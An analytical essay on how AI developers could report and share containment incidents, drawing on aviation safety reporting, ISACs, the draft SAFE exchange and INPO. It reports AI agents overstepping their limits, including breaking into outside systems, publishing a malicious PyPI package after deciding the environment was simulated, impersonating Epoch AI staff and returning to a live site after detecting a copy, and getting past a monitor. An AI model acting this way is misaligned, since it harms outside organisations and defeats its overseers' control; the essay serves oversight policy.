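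An automated FAA system also flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, according to the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). They had focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and the rules let helicopter pilots pass close to airliners they could see. Price (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. An AI registry could make the same mistake if its staff asked only whether a developer had followed its own procedures.

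Some measurements made Reagan look fairly safe. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems there issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the system on these aircraft does not issue such instructions below 900 feet when descending, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. ASIAS data showed some risk farther from the airport but could not show that it continued closer in. A low number of alerts could mislead AI developers in the same way if the monitor doesn't cover the relevant part of a test.

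The people who could have changed their behaviour often did not know they were involved. A helicopter with no collision-avoidance system could trigger an alarm in an airliner without the helicopter pilot finding out. When one operator learned that its helicopters had triggered such alarms, it changed its procedures. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and pilots in the brigade that flew the route had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in such events while the data is still available.

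Some controllers at Reagan also knew about the danger. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled little feedback from senior managers about why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for ground movement. It required annual reviews of such charts but could not show investigators that it had carried them out.

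The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations. More reports would not have solved these failures. An AI registry therefore needs someone with a duty to respond to its alerts. It could send each alert to a named executive at every developer, who would have to report by a fixed date what the company had checked and changed. The registry could then publish how many had replied. If an outside body had expected a written answer, OpenAI's on-call staff might have found it harder to dismiss the alert of 27 June.

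### Hiding a report among a few developers

ASRS protects its reporters well. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. But NASA can hide each reporter among many others. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone. Once NASA has removed the airline, flight number and date, any of thousands of crews could have made a reported altitude mistake.

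The PyPI case would be much harder to anonymise. Even if a registry replaced "Anthropic", "Mythos 5" and "Irregular" with general terms, the record would still describe an agent that published a malicious package, which ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company. Anyone at PyPI or the security company could recognise the event, and other developers could match it with news reports or what they heard from a shared supplier. To prevent that, the registry would have to reduce the record to something like "an agent reached the internet through an open connection in a supplied test environment".

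That sentence is still useful, because any developer could check its own suppliers' environments for open connections. But it leaves out why the agent carried on. ASRS was designed to collect that sort of explanation from pilots, and it can publish their narratives because so many flights resemble one another. In AI, the most instructive part of an incident is often the part most likely to identify the developer. An AI registry could release the description of the fault immediately and the explanation later, once several similar incidents had accumulated or the developer had agreed to be named.

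Containment incidents are rare, and few organisations run enough tests to produce many, so it may take too long to wait until there are enough similar reports to hide who filed each one. Developers should probably assume that their competitors will identify them. A registry can more credibly promise that nobody will use a report against the developer that filed it, which depends more on legal protection than on removing names.

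### Reports from employees and evaluators

The pool of possible reporters would be larger if individuals could report, as they do to ASRS, because frontier developers and their evaluators employ thousands of people. Employees could also report incidents their company had decided to keep to itself, such as Google's May break-ins or the posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki. If only companies could report, a registry would depend on the same managers who had decided not to disclose these incidents.

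A registry can easily hide a reporter's identity from the public, but not from the reporter's employer. Perhaps a dozen people know about an incident, and company records may show who opened the transcript. If the registry asked only that company for an explanation, managers would know that someone inside had reported. The registry could instead ask every developer the same question, such as whether any of their test environments had an open connection. The company with the problem would learn that it needed to check, but not that one of its own staff had prompted the question.

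A waiver like the FAA's would not be enough to protect an AI engineer who reports an incident, because the engineer has more to fear from dismissal, a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement or a quiet loss of future work than from a regulator. ASAP is a better model, since it usually rests on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union. Few AI researchers have a union that could sign such an agreement, so the law would probably have to do more. At a minimum, it would need to forbid retaliation, override confidentiality agreements for reports to the registry and protect people who reported honestly but turned out to be wrong.

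Even a long-established scheme may not remove the fear of retaliation. Controllers at Reagan said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until her retirement was final. She described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices, and said that some events were not reported even though the rules required it. At the NTSB's hearing, officials separated managers from their subordinates because of concern that the managers were influencing the subordinates' answers.

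Besides fear, research cited by the NTSB found that pilots fail to report because it takes effort and because they doubt that anything will change. ASRS tries to address this by replying to everyone who files a report. In Reynard's time, analysts sent back the strip with a letter of thanks and the latest safety newsletter, and sometimes added a personal note. An engineer who reported an open connection would have more reason to report again if the registry replied that two other developers had found and closed the same gap.

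Evaluators' staff need the same protection, and it would have to extend to contractors. The information they hold usually belongs to the evaluator's customers. An Irregular employee who had gone to a registry before the firm's customers commented publicly could have warned other developers sooner, but the firm might have lost its contracts. Protecting the individual would therefore not be enough. Developers would also have to agree in their contracts that an evaluator may report a fault without asking them first.

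## Sharing among members: ISACs and the SAFE exchange

The firms that supply information to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) also pay for the centre and oversee it, whereas NASA collects pilots' reports as a body outside the airline industry. The US government has encouraged such centres since 1998, when a presidential directive proposed one for operators of essential services such as banks and power companies. Several plans for AI resemble an ISAC. The most detailed is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), but in August 2026 three of the developers it would most need had not joined the alliance behind it.

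### How banks share warnings

The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), a private non-profit, opened in 1999 and has thousands of member firms. Fees rise with a firm's size. A member that spots a new attack can submit the details anonymously or under its own name. The centre's analysts check the submission, compare it with others and send members an alert. They also exchange information with the US Treasury and CISA.

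Much of what members share is indicators, which are traces of an attack such as the address of the attacking computer or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A second bank can load an indicator into its defences without knowing which bank the attacker hit first. Containment failures leave similar traces. In the Irregular case, a useful indicator would have been the name of the test environment with the open connection and the dates the connection was open. Irregular's other customers could have searched their logs for it without reading any transcripts from Anthropic.

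But a bank that reports an attack is usually reporting a crime against it, whereas a developer whose agent escapes has to report its own failure. FS-ISAC's record is therefore better evidence of whether rivals can exchange warnings than of whether they will admit mistakes.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by an international association of incident-response teams, to control how recipients share a warning. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must ask the sender first. The table applies the current labels to the Irregular case.

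| Label | Who may receive the information | What it might have covered |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | A victim's stolen credentials |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | How the agent got past a developer's monitor |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The name of the faulty test environment |
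| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to check supplied environments for open connections |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A public account of the break-ins |

If Anthropic had labeled its message to Irregular as AMBER, Irregular could have warned its other customers immediately, but under AMBER+STRICT it would have needed Anthropic's permission. A registry could make AMBER the default for faults in a supplier's product, since the supplier's other customers are most likely to have the same problem.

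The protocol is a convention, so a member who ignores a label mainly risks losing the others' trust. A label also doesn't hide the sender. Three developers who received an AMBER warning about one evaluator's environment would know that it came from the evaluator or another of its customers, and they could probably guess which.

### Who contributes and who only reads

Members of any sharing scheme can read the warnings without supplying any. This happened in Automated Indicator Sharing, a government system through which CISA exchanges indicators with companies, ISACs and public agencies. In mid-2018, about two years after it opened, only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing data, though many more were receiving it. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and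 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

These figures describe a government feed, and members of an industry body may know and trust one another better, but the figures still suggest that counting members is a poor way to judge an exchange. An AI exchange would be especially fragile because so few companies train frontier models. A developer that searched its logs much more thoroughly than the others might supply most of the records, and the exchange would have little left if it withdrew.

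Some members that only read reports would still be useful. A small evaluator may never have an incident to report, but if it reads a warning and closes an open connection, it protects all its customers. An exchange could ask such members to report what they checked, which would show whether anyone was acting on the warnings. The aviation authorities often could not show this before the Washington collision.

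### The channels AI companies already have

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across essential industries. Singh still described it as a plan in the online magazine ProMarket in spring 2026, and it does not appear to have opened since. Singh argues that a supervised centre would give AI companies less reason to form private consortia such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software.

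The White House had already announced a different body in July 2026, a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws found by AI to avoid duplicating work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. The group's announced purpose covers the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory, but it does not obviously cover an evaluator's open internet connection or an agent that carries on after recognising a real target.

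Frontier developers have had their own channel for longer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists information sharing as one of the Forum's three main tasks. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A containment incident could fit any of those categories.

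The Forum has shown that these companies can share information when they want to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of another company's model. A company that spots suspicious accounts can describe them to the others, much as a bank would share an attacker's address. All three companies are potential victims, and reporting these accounts doesn't embarrass any of them.

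The Forum seems to have been much less useful in July. Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged to it, but OpenAI learned of the fault in Irregular's environments from Irregular, six days after Anthropic's first discovery. Google, another founder, learned of its own break-ins only at the end of the month. The Forum may have shared something privately, but if so, it did not reach OpenAI before Irregular's call.

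### A standards body for three companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the organisation by early 2027, without government oversight.

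The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA gets much of its power from the law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join and has the federal securities regulator oversee FINRA's rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. That plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's summary of the reporting on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

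The new body would write standards for reporting incidents, support outside testing before a model's release and accredit auditors. It could settle some of the disagreements over definitions and counting if its members adopted one set of rules. It is less clear whether it would also receive reports and warn other developers. The planners do not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. In the Irregular case, a warning sent only to the founders would not have reached Meta. Some people in the industry worry that the body's standards could become a barrier to smaller competitors.

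The table compares these channels with SAFE, the only one designed mainly for incidents involving agents.

| Channel | State in late 2026 | What members share | Use for containment incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Planned | AI security threats | Depends on its final scope |
| Frontier Model Forum | Running | Flaws, threats, worrying capabilities and signs of model copying | Possible under its agreement |
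| Project Glasswing | Running | Flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview | Little |
| US coordination group | Announced in July | Software flaws found by AI | Only when an agent exploits such a flaw |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Not settled | Would set reporting standards |
| SAFE exchange | Draft | Incidents and near misses involving agents | Its main purpose |

### Who drafted SAFE

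The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and published the SAFE draft on 4 August. Hugging Face helped write it, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. By then the alliance had grown from about two dozen organisations to more than 120, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

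Most of these members are more likely to use agents, or be harmed by them, than to train frontier models. They could tell SAFE a lot about attacks that reached their systems, but much less about why an agent attacked.

The alliance may also be a poor fit for the three missing companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as a foundation of secure AI, whereas the three companies keep their most capable models closed. The SAFE proposal is meant to reduce this problem by applying the same process to open and closed systems and by preventing any one vendor or part of the industry from controlling the findings.

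None of the three appears to have joined since August. In early September the alliance was still asking for comments on the draft. OpenAI had meanwhile signed a separate appeal with more than 130 companies. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* describes it as a call for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats, which is a much looser commitment than a duty to report one's own incidents. When OpenAI published its disclosure rules on 16 September, Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". That was accurate, since SAFE was only a draft, but OpenAI could have joined the discussion of it.

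### What members would have to report

Axios lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

The draft also covers some near misses. It provides that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Mythos 5 had concluded that its environment was simulated before it put a malicious package on PyPI. The draft would have required Anthropic to report the incident even while the company still considered it mainly an operational failure.

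The main categories nevertheless come close to requiring a victim. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package service was the best warning of the attack on Hugging Face, but the service was an internal system. Unless the agents breached confidential information held there, the takeover would have counted under SAFE only as a near miss. Kimi K3's visit to GitHub raises the same difficulty because the model read a public site without breaking into anything. SAFE's value as an early-warning system would therefore depend heavily on which near misses the final text included.

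Members would also have to keep evidence, including prompts, the agent's activity traces, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder and said SAFE followed NASA's reporting scheme. NASA's scheme relies mainly on people's own accounts, while accident investigators use flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two approaches by backing voluntary reports with detailed records.

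The combination would help analysts check a report, but it would also create risks that NASA avoids by destroying the originals. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from a company that sells agent software, points out that a plaintiff could demand the preserved records in court. The draft offers no safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But the companies with the most to report were not yet members, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

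### Who would run the exchange

The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's planned governance as independent and representative of the whole AI industry. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". Analysts would review the whole system around an agent, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers, and look for controls that had failed repeatedly. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and safe configurations for other organisations to use. A reusable test for open connections would have helped every customer of Irregular and customers of other evaluators.

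TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) says reports would go to the alliance itself, so analysts from competing companies might read them. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, makes a related criticism in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Aviation reports go to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in them, but SAFE has no equivalent. Accascina would let public-interest institutions help define incidents and distribute the lessons, though he does not want governments to run the exchange. The OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, is one possible institution for this role.

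Accascina also wants the lessons to reach everyone, because people outside the alliance build agents from open models and will repeat mistakes that members already understand. According to Justin Philip Flores, a reader, a cloud firewall caught an agent called ROME escaping during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. He said the company's researchers described the escape in a much longer paper, but the press did not notice for months. Publishing a lesson does not ensure that the people who need it will see it, so an exchange would also have to find them and send it to them.

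Flores's main objection is that an AI exchange would depend on companies volunteering evidence, whereas air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report. Accascina conceded this but said SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. The objection is strongest for incidents inside a developer's own network. For attacks on other organisations, members such as Hugging Face could report what they saw, and SAFE could ask developers to explain it.

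SAFE would have little power to make organisations explain themselves, because its commitments would bind only those that chose to join. If a member missed a deadline, the others could complain or perhaps ask it to leave, but a member that left would also stop reporting.

### SAFE's deadlines and OpenAI's

OpenAI's September rules are the closest thing to a working alternative. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams place it on one of three tracks. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree. The table compares the reported deadlines.

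| Step | SAFE draft | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | No fixed time |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure | 72 hours | No fixed time |
| File a confidential report | Four business days | None |
| Tell the public about a simple case | Preliminary report within 30 days | Six business days, or 12 after a minor investigation |
| Tell the public about a complex case involving others | Preliminary report within 30 days, with exceptions | Longer, with an optional initial notice |
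| Report on repairs | 90 days | No fixed time |

OpenAI's rules are faster for simple cases, but SAFE's are stricter when an agent has harmed another organisation. The Medicare incident shows why the stricter rule matters. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the government after discovering that its agent had got into the Australian portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. SAFE's separate deadlines are designed to prevent such delays by requiring a company to notify the victim and file a first report while it is still investigating.

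A developer could combine the two sets of rules by following OpenAI's timetable for mild cases and SAFE's for break-ins, and by also sending every public notice to the exchange. OpenAI would mainly have to add a confidential first report and a firm deadline for notifying victims.

### One incident, day by day

Suppose a developer discovers on a Thursday that its agent broke into a payroll company during a test and copied records belonging to 40 of that company's customers. An evaluator built the test environment, and two rival developers also use it. The evaluator and all three developers belong to SAFE, and every deadline is counted from the discovery.

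| Day | Step | Who has been told |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, day 0 | The developer alerts the payroll company | The payroll company |
| Sunday, day 3 | The 72-hour deadline for customers expires | 40 more businesses |
| Wednesday, day 6 | The confidential report is due | SAFE's analysts |
| Saturday, day 30 | The preliminary public report is due | The public |
| Wednesday, day 90 | The update on repairs is due | SAFE, and perhaps the public |

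By Sunday, 40 businesses that have not promised to keep the break-in confidential know about it, but the developer has another three days to tell SAFE. If one of the businesses calls a journalist, the rival developers may read about the incident before any analyst can explain the fault. The developer could avoid this by sending SAFE a short notice when it alerts the payroll company and sending the details later.

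On Wednesday SAFE has to decide what to tell the two rivals. None of the reported deadlines covers this step. The alliance promises to inform "affected parties" promptly, but it isn't clear that this includes the rivals, since their agents may not have attacked anyone yet. A precise warning would name the evaluator's environment, and the rivals could then work out who had probably filed the report. A vague warning would protect the developer's anonymity for longer, but the rivals would have to check every supplier while their own tests kept running. The precise warning is better here, since the public report is due in less than four weeks anyway.

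By day 30 the developer's identity is public, so anyone can match the developer to an anonymous finding that SAFE has already released. The explanation of the incident can still be kept confidential. The public report could state what the agent did, when and to whom, while the confidential report included the names of staff, their decisions and the exact weakness in the monitor. A developer that expected SAFE to publish everything would probably write a much less useful report on day 6.

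The 30-day deadline also has exceptions for "security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. After a break-in, a company can almost always point to a possible lawsuit or an unfinished investigation. Accascina would keep exceptions narrow, limit how long they last and have someone outside the company review them. Without that review, a company could stay silent long after day 30 and still claim to be following the rules.

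A report filed on time may still be wrong. Anthropic made its first discovery on 23 July, so a preliminary report would have been due 30 days later, on 22 August, but the company did not publish its revised explanation until 31 August. The preliminary report could therefore have repeated the earlier view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. The 90-day update would have been the natural place to correct it, provided that SAFE required a new explanation as well as a list of repairs.

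A bigger problem is that the deadlines would have allowed a warning to come too late in the Irregular case. Four business days after 23 July was Wednesday 29 July, the day OpenAI heard from Irregular even without an exchange. AISI had stopped its test of Mythos 5 the day before, so a report filed on the deadline would not have helped it. SAFE's timetable would have helped more with Google's slow confirmation of its break-ins. To warn other developers in time, SAFE would need a first notice within about a day, even if it contained only the environment's name and an instruction to disconnect it.

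## Why a developer would report a failure to its rivals

A developer that reports a failure bears the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. SAFE's draft deadlines would not change this, because a developer that disliked them could stay out. Economists began studying the same problem in computer security soon after the first ISACs opened, and their models help show which rules might persuade a developer to report.

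### Why firms keep quiet

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money to prevent breaches. Each firm chooses the spending, x, that minimizes P × L + x, where P is the chance of a breach and L is the loss from one. P falls when the firm spends more, and also when the other firm shares what it has learned from its own spending. In the model, sharing costs nothing and a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach.

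In the simplest version, a rival's information directly replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 100 on its own, and both agree to share half of what they learn. Each then needs to spend only about 67, because the other's shared half is worth the remaining 33. They are as secure as before, and each saves a third. But if the first firm stops sharing, the second must spend 100 again. Half of what the second learns still reaches the first, which now needs to spend only 50. The second firm gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing, and once it stops, both are back at 100.

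Gordon and colleagues prove that when two firms choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium (an outcome where neither can do better by changing its own choice) is for neither to share anything. An AI developer that stayed silent could profit in the same way, because its rivals would have to search their own logs more thoroughly and it could still read whatever they published.

Sharing can also make a firm less careful. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that received information cut its security spending so much that its chance of a breach rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm still came out ahead because it saved more than it expected to lose. But the model leaves out harm to outsiders. When an AI agent escapes, much of the harm may fall on an organisation such as Hugging Face, so a developer could save money while increasing the risk to others.

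The paper would fix this by having the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed rebate. Each firm would then care about its rivals' breaches as much as its own. But to set the rebate, the body would need to know how vulnerable each member was and how much a breach would cost it, and no AI registry is likely to know that soon.

### When rivals gain from sharing

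Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers. Two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Security shifts the demand for each firm's product as follows:

Shift in demand = own spending − part of the rival's spending + d × (rival's spending × fraction the rival shares) − leakage costs

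The number d measures how much more customers trust a firm when they know it is learning from its rival. Leakage costs are the sales a firm loses if the failures it has shared become public.

A firm that shares information first helps its rival by increasing demand for the rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the firm that shared charge more too. This effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, so the model predicts more sharing in more competitive industries. It also predicts that larger firms share more. No firm shares everything, because the costs of leaks eventually outweigh the gain.

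On this account, frontier developers should share a lot because their models compete closely, but only if d is positive. Otherwise, neither firm shares anything. For d to be positive, customers would have to trust Google's agents more because Anthropic had told Google about a fault, which they can't do if they don't know the exchange exists. A registry could help by publishing its list of members while keeping their reports confidential.

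The prediction also weakens if security costs rise with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost per sale, which lets it cut prices. AI probably fits this case in part, because monitoring an agent costs money on every run.

Developers have reason to worry that a registry would leak their reports. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a software company that ended its relationship with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for security reports, in January 2003. The company said CERT had passed on its findings about a vulnerability, and it believed potential competitors had received them.

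Neither paper tests its model against data, and Gal-Or and Ghose called for studies of what sharing bodies do. The US government's indicator feed, which had few contributors and many readers, looks more like the free-rider model. But it covered many industries, so it is weak evidence about direct competitors. Events in the summer of 2026 fit another of Gal-Or and Ghose's predictions, that a firm which commits to sharing first will draw its rival into sharing more. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, and disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta followed within about two weeks. But those three shared a supplier that knew about the fault, so they may simply have expected the news to come out.

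### An illustration with four developers

In this invented example, four developers each have one incident to report. A report is worth 3 to each of the three rivals and leaves the reporter 5 worse off. If all four report, each gains 9 from the others' reports and loses 5 by making its own, for a net gain of 4. A developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 9. Staying silent leaves a developer 5 better off whatever the others do, so none of them reports and all four miss the gain of 4.

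The table changes one rule at a time, and then combines some of the changes.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 5 | 0 | No |
| Confidentiality cuts the chance of exposure to 20% | 1 | 0 | No |
| A hidden incident has a 30% chance of surfacing, and then costs 10 | 5 | 3 | No |
| A member caught hiding loses the others' reports, worth 9 (30% chance) | 5 | 2.7 | No |
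| Confidentiality, and hidden incidents can surface | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Hidden incidents can surface, and members caught hiding lose the reports | 5 | 5.7 | Yes |

At these numbers, none of the three changes is enough by itself. Confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting to 1, if the whole cost comes from exposure, but a developer still loses nothing by staying silent. The threat of losing the others' reports works alone only if the chance of being caught exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent, because 9 × 5/9 = 5.

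Reporting confidentially can still be better for a developer than hiding an incident, even if the victim might go public after the report. The incident could then come out through the registry or the victim, and the chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent. If exposure still causes a loss of only 5 when the developer has reported, the expected loss from reporting rises to 2.2, which is less than the 3 for hiding.

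Members might hesitate to cut a developer off, because they would lose its future reports and its agents would be more likely to repeat a known mistake on somebody else's systems. A registry could keep sending urgent warnings to everyone and withhold only its detailed analyses, but a milder penalty would deter less.

### What 2026 suggests about the numbers

Several incidents surfaced without the developer's help, including the attack on Hugging Face, the posts on the German wiki and Google's break-ins. These cases show that hiding an incident is risky, but not how risky, because nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, which suggests that a developer could often rely on a victim's silence.

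A developer has more reason to report a failure when the victim watches its own systems closely. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they tried to break in and posed as Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but twice they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Both organisations published detailed accounts in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. In the illustration, such certainty would raise the harm to a developer of hiding a failure from 3 to 10, enough to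 make reporting worthwhile even without confidentiality.

How useful a report is to rivals also varies widely. The fault in Irregular's environments mattered to at least four developers, while a report on the Medicare portal would have been of little use to OpenAI's competitors. When developers share a supplier, a report is more useful and hiding the fault is riskier, because the supplier may tell its other customers. Developers therefore have the most reason to report the faults that their rivals most need to know about.

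The evidence is weakest on how much exposure harms a developer. OpenAI drew criticism for its silence about the wiki, but Meta, which disclosed its break-in, received a letter from a senator. Nobody has shown which company was harmed more.

### How nuclear operators came to share

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and they have exchanged frank reviews ever since. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examines INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

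At that time, about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were INPO's permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry. No one on short-term loan came from the company under inspection. INPO shared useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and read out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

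Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that the operators jointly own, could also look at the grades but not take copies, and it charged better plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that its oversight was equally good, and none had ever tried. NEIL has little competition. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), it insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities.

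INPO thus changes several numbers in the illustration. Confidentiality makes candour less risky, and inspections make problems harder to hide because visitors look for ones that a company hasn't volunteered. Insurance makes leaving expensive. The regulator also acts as a backstop, since INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees had been sleeping on the job. The regulator shut the plant, INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

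*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to improve safety, though regulation and technology changed over the same period. It also notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO depends on money from the industry it inspects.

### Whether one accident would hurt every AI developer

After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", a phrase *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes from a history of INPO. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers are in a similar position. One company's carelessness could bring a public and regulatory backlash against all of them, but each has an incentive to cut corners because most of the backlash would fall on its competitors.

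The bond between AI developers is weaker because their customers can switch to a rival. Most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories, so an accident at one plant didn't send its customers to another operator. Gordon and colleagues point out that profiting from a rival's breach by itself gives a firm a reason to withhold information, but they left this out of their model to study subtler obstacles. A modest break-in, like most of the incidents of 2026, may therefore help competitors, while a disaster would probably hurt them all.

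INPO itself is finding it harder to work with companies that compete on design. In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), the INPO executive says that developers of new reactors want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to them. He also says that INPO has had little contact with some developers of very small reactors.

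Companies that share a danger may not act together on it until an accident makes it vivid. In 1975, Congress required nuclear operators to help pay for one another's major accidents, a requirement similar to the charge Gordon and colleagues later proposed. Trout notes that the operators still set up no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. He attributes the delay partly to the payments being due only after an accident.

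AI developers have at least begun earlier. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start, but one with a very long way to go. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the Forum's members exchange information, so outsiders can't judge how frank they are. The planned Standards Authority also suggests that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic see some common interest. But a disaster could come from a developer outside either group, or from someone running a copy of an open-weight model.

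### Lawsuits, share prices and secret models

Reporting a failure can do more than embarrass an AI company, because a resulting lawsuit can expose much more than the report did. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed for a settlement to stop the publicity, and the case ended abruptly. A shared reputation may lead companies to tell each other more, but it also gives them a common reason to withhold information from the public.

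Stock markets give developers reasons both to delay a report and to file it promptly. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that some security breaches significantly reduced the affected firms' market value. A company about to sell shares would be tempted to delay a report until after the sale. But investors who later discovered the delay could sue, and a dated report in the registry would help them show what managers had known. Listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, face the same problem whenever their shares trade.

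A report can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. When Anthropic described the break-in by its internal research model, competitors learned that the model existed and something about its skill at hacking. These companies will read each other's incident reports closely, since they already pay heavily for individual people's knowledge. Felstead cites a pay package of more than $200 million for a single recruit as a sign of how fiercely they compete.

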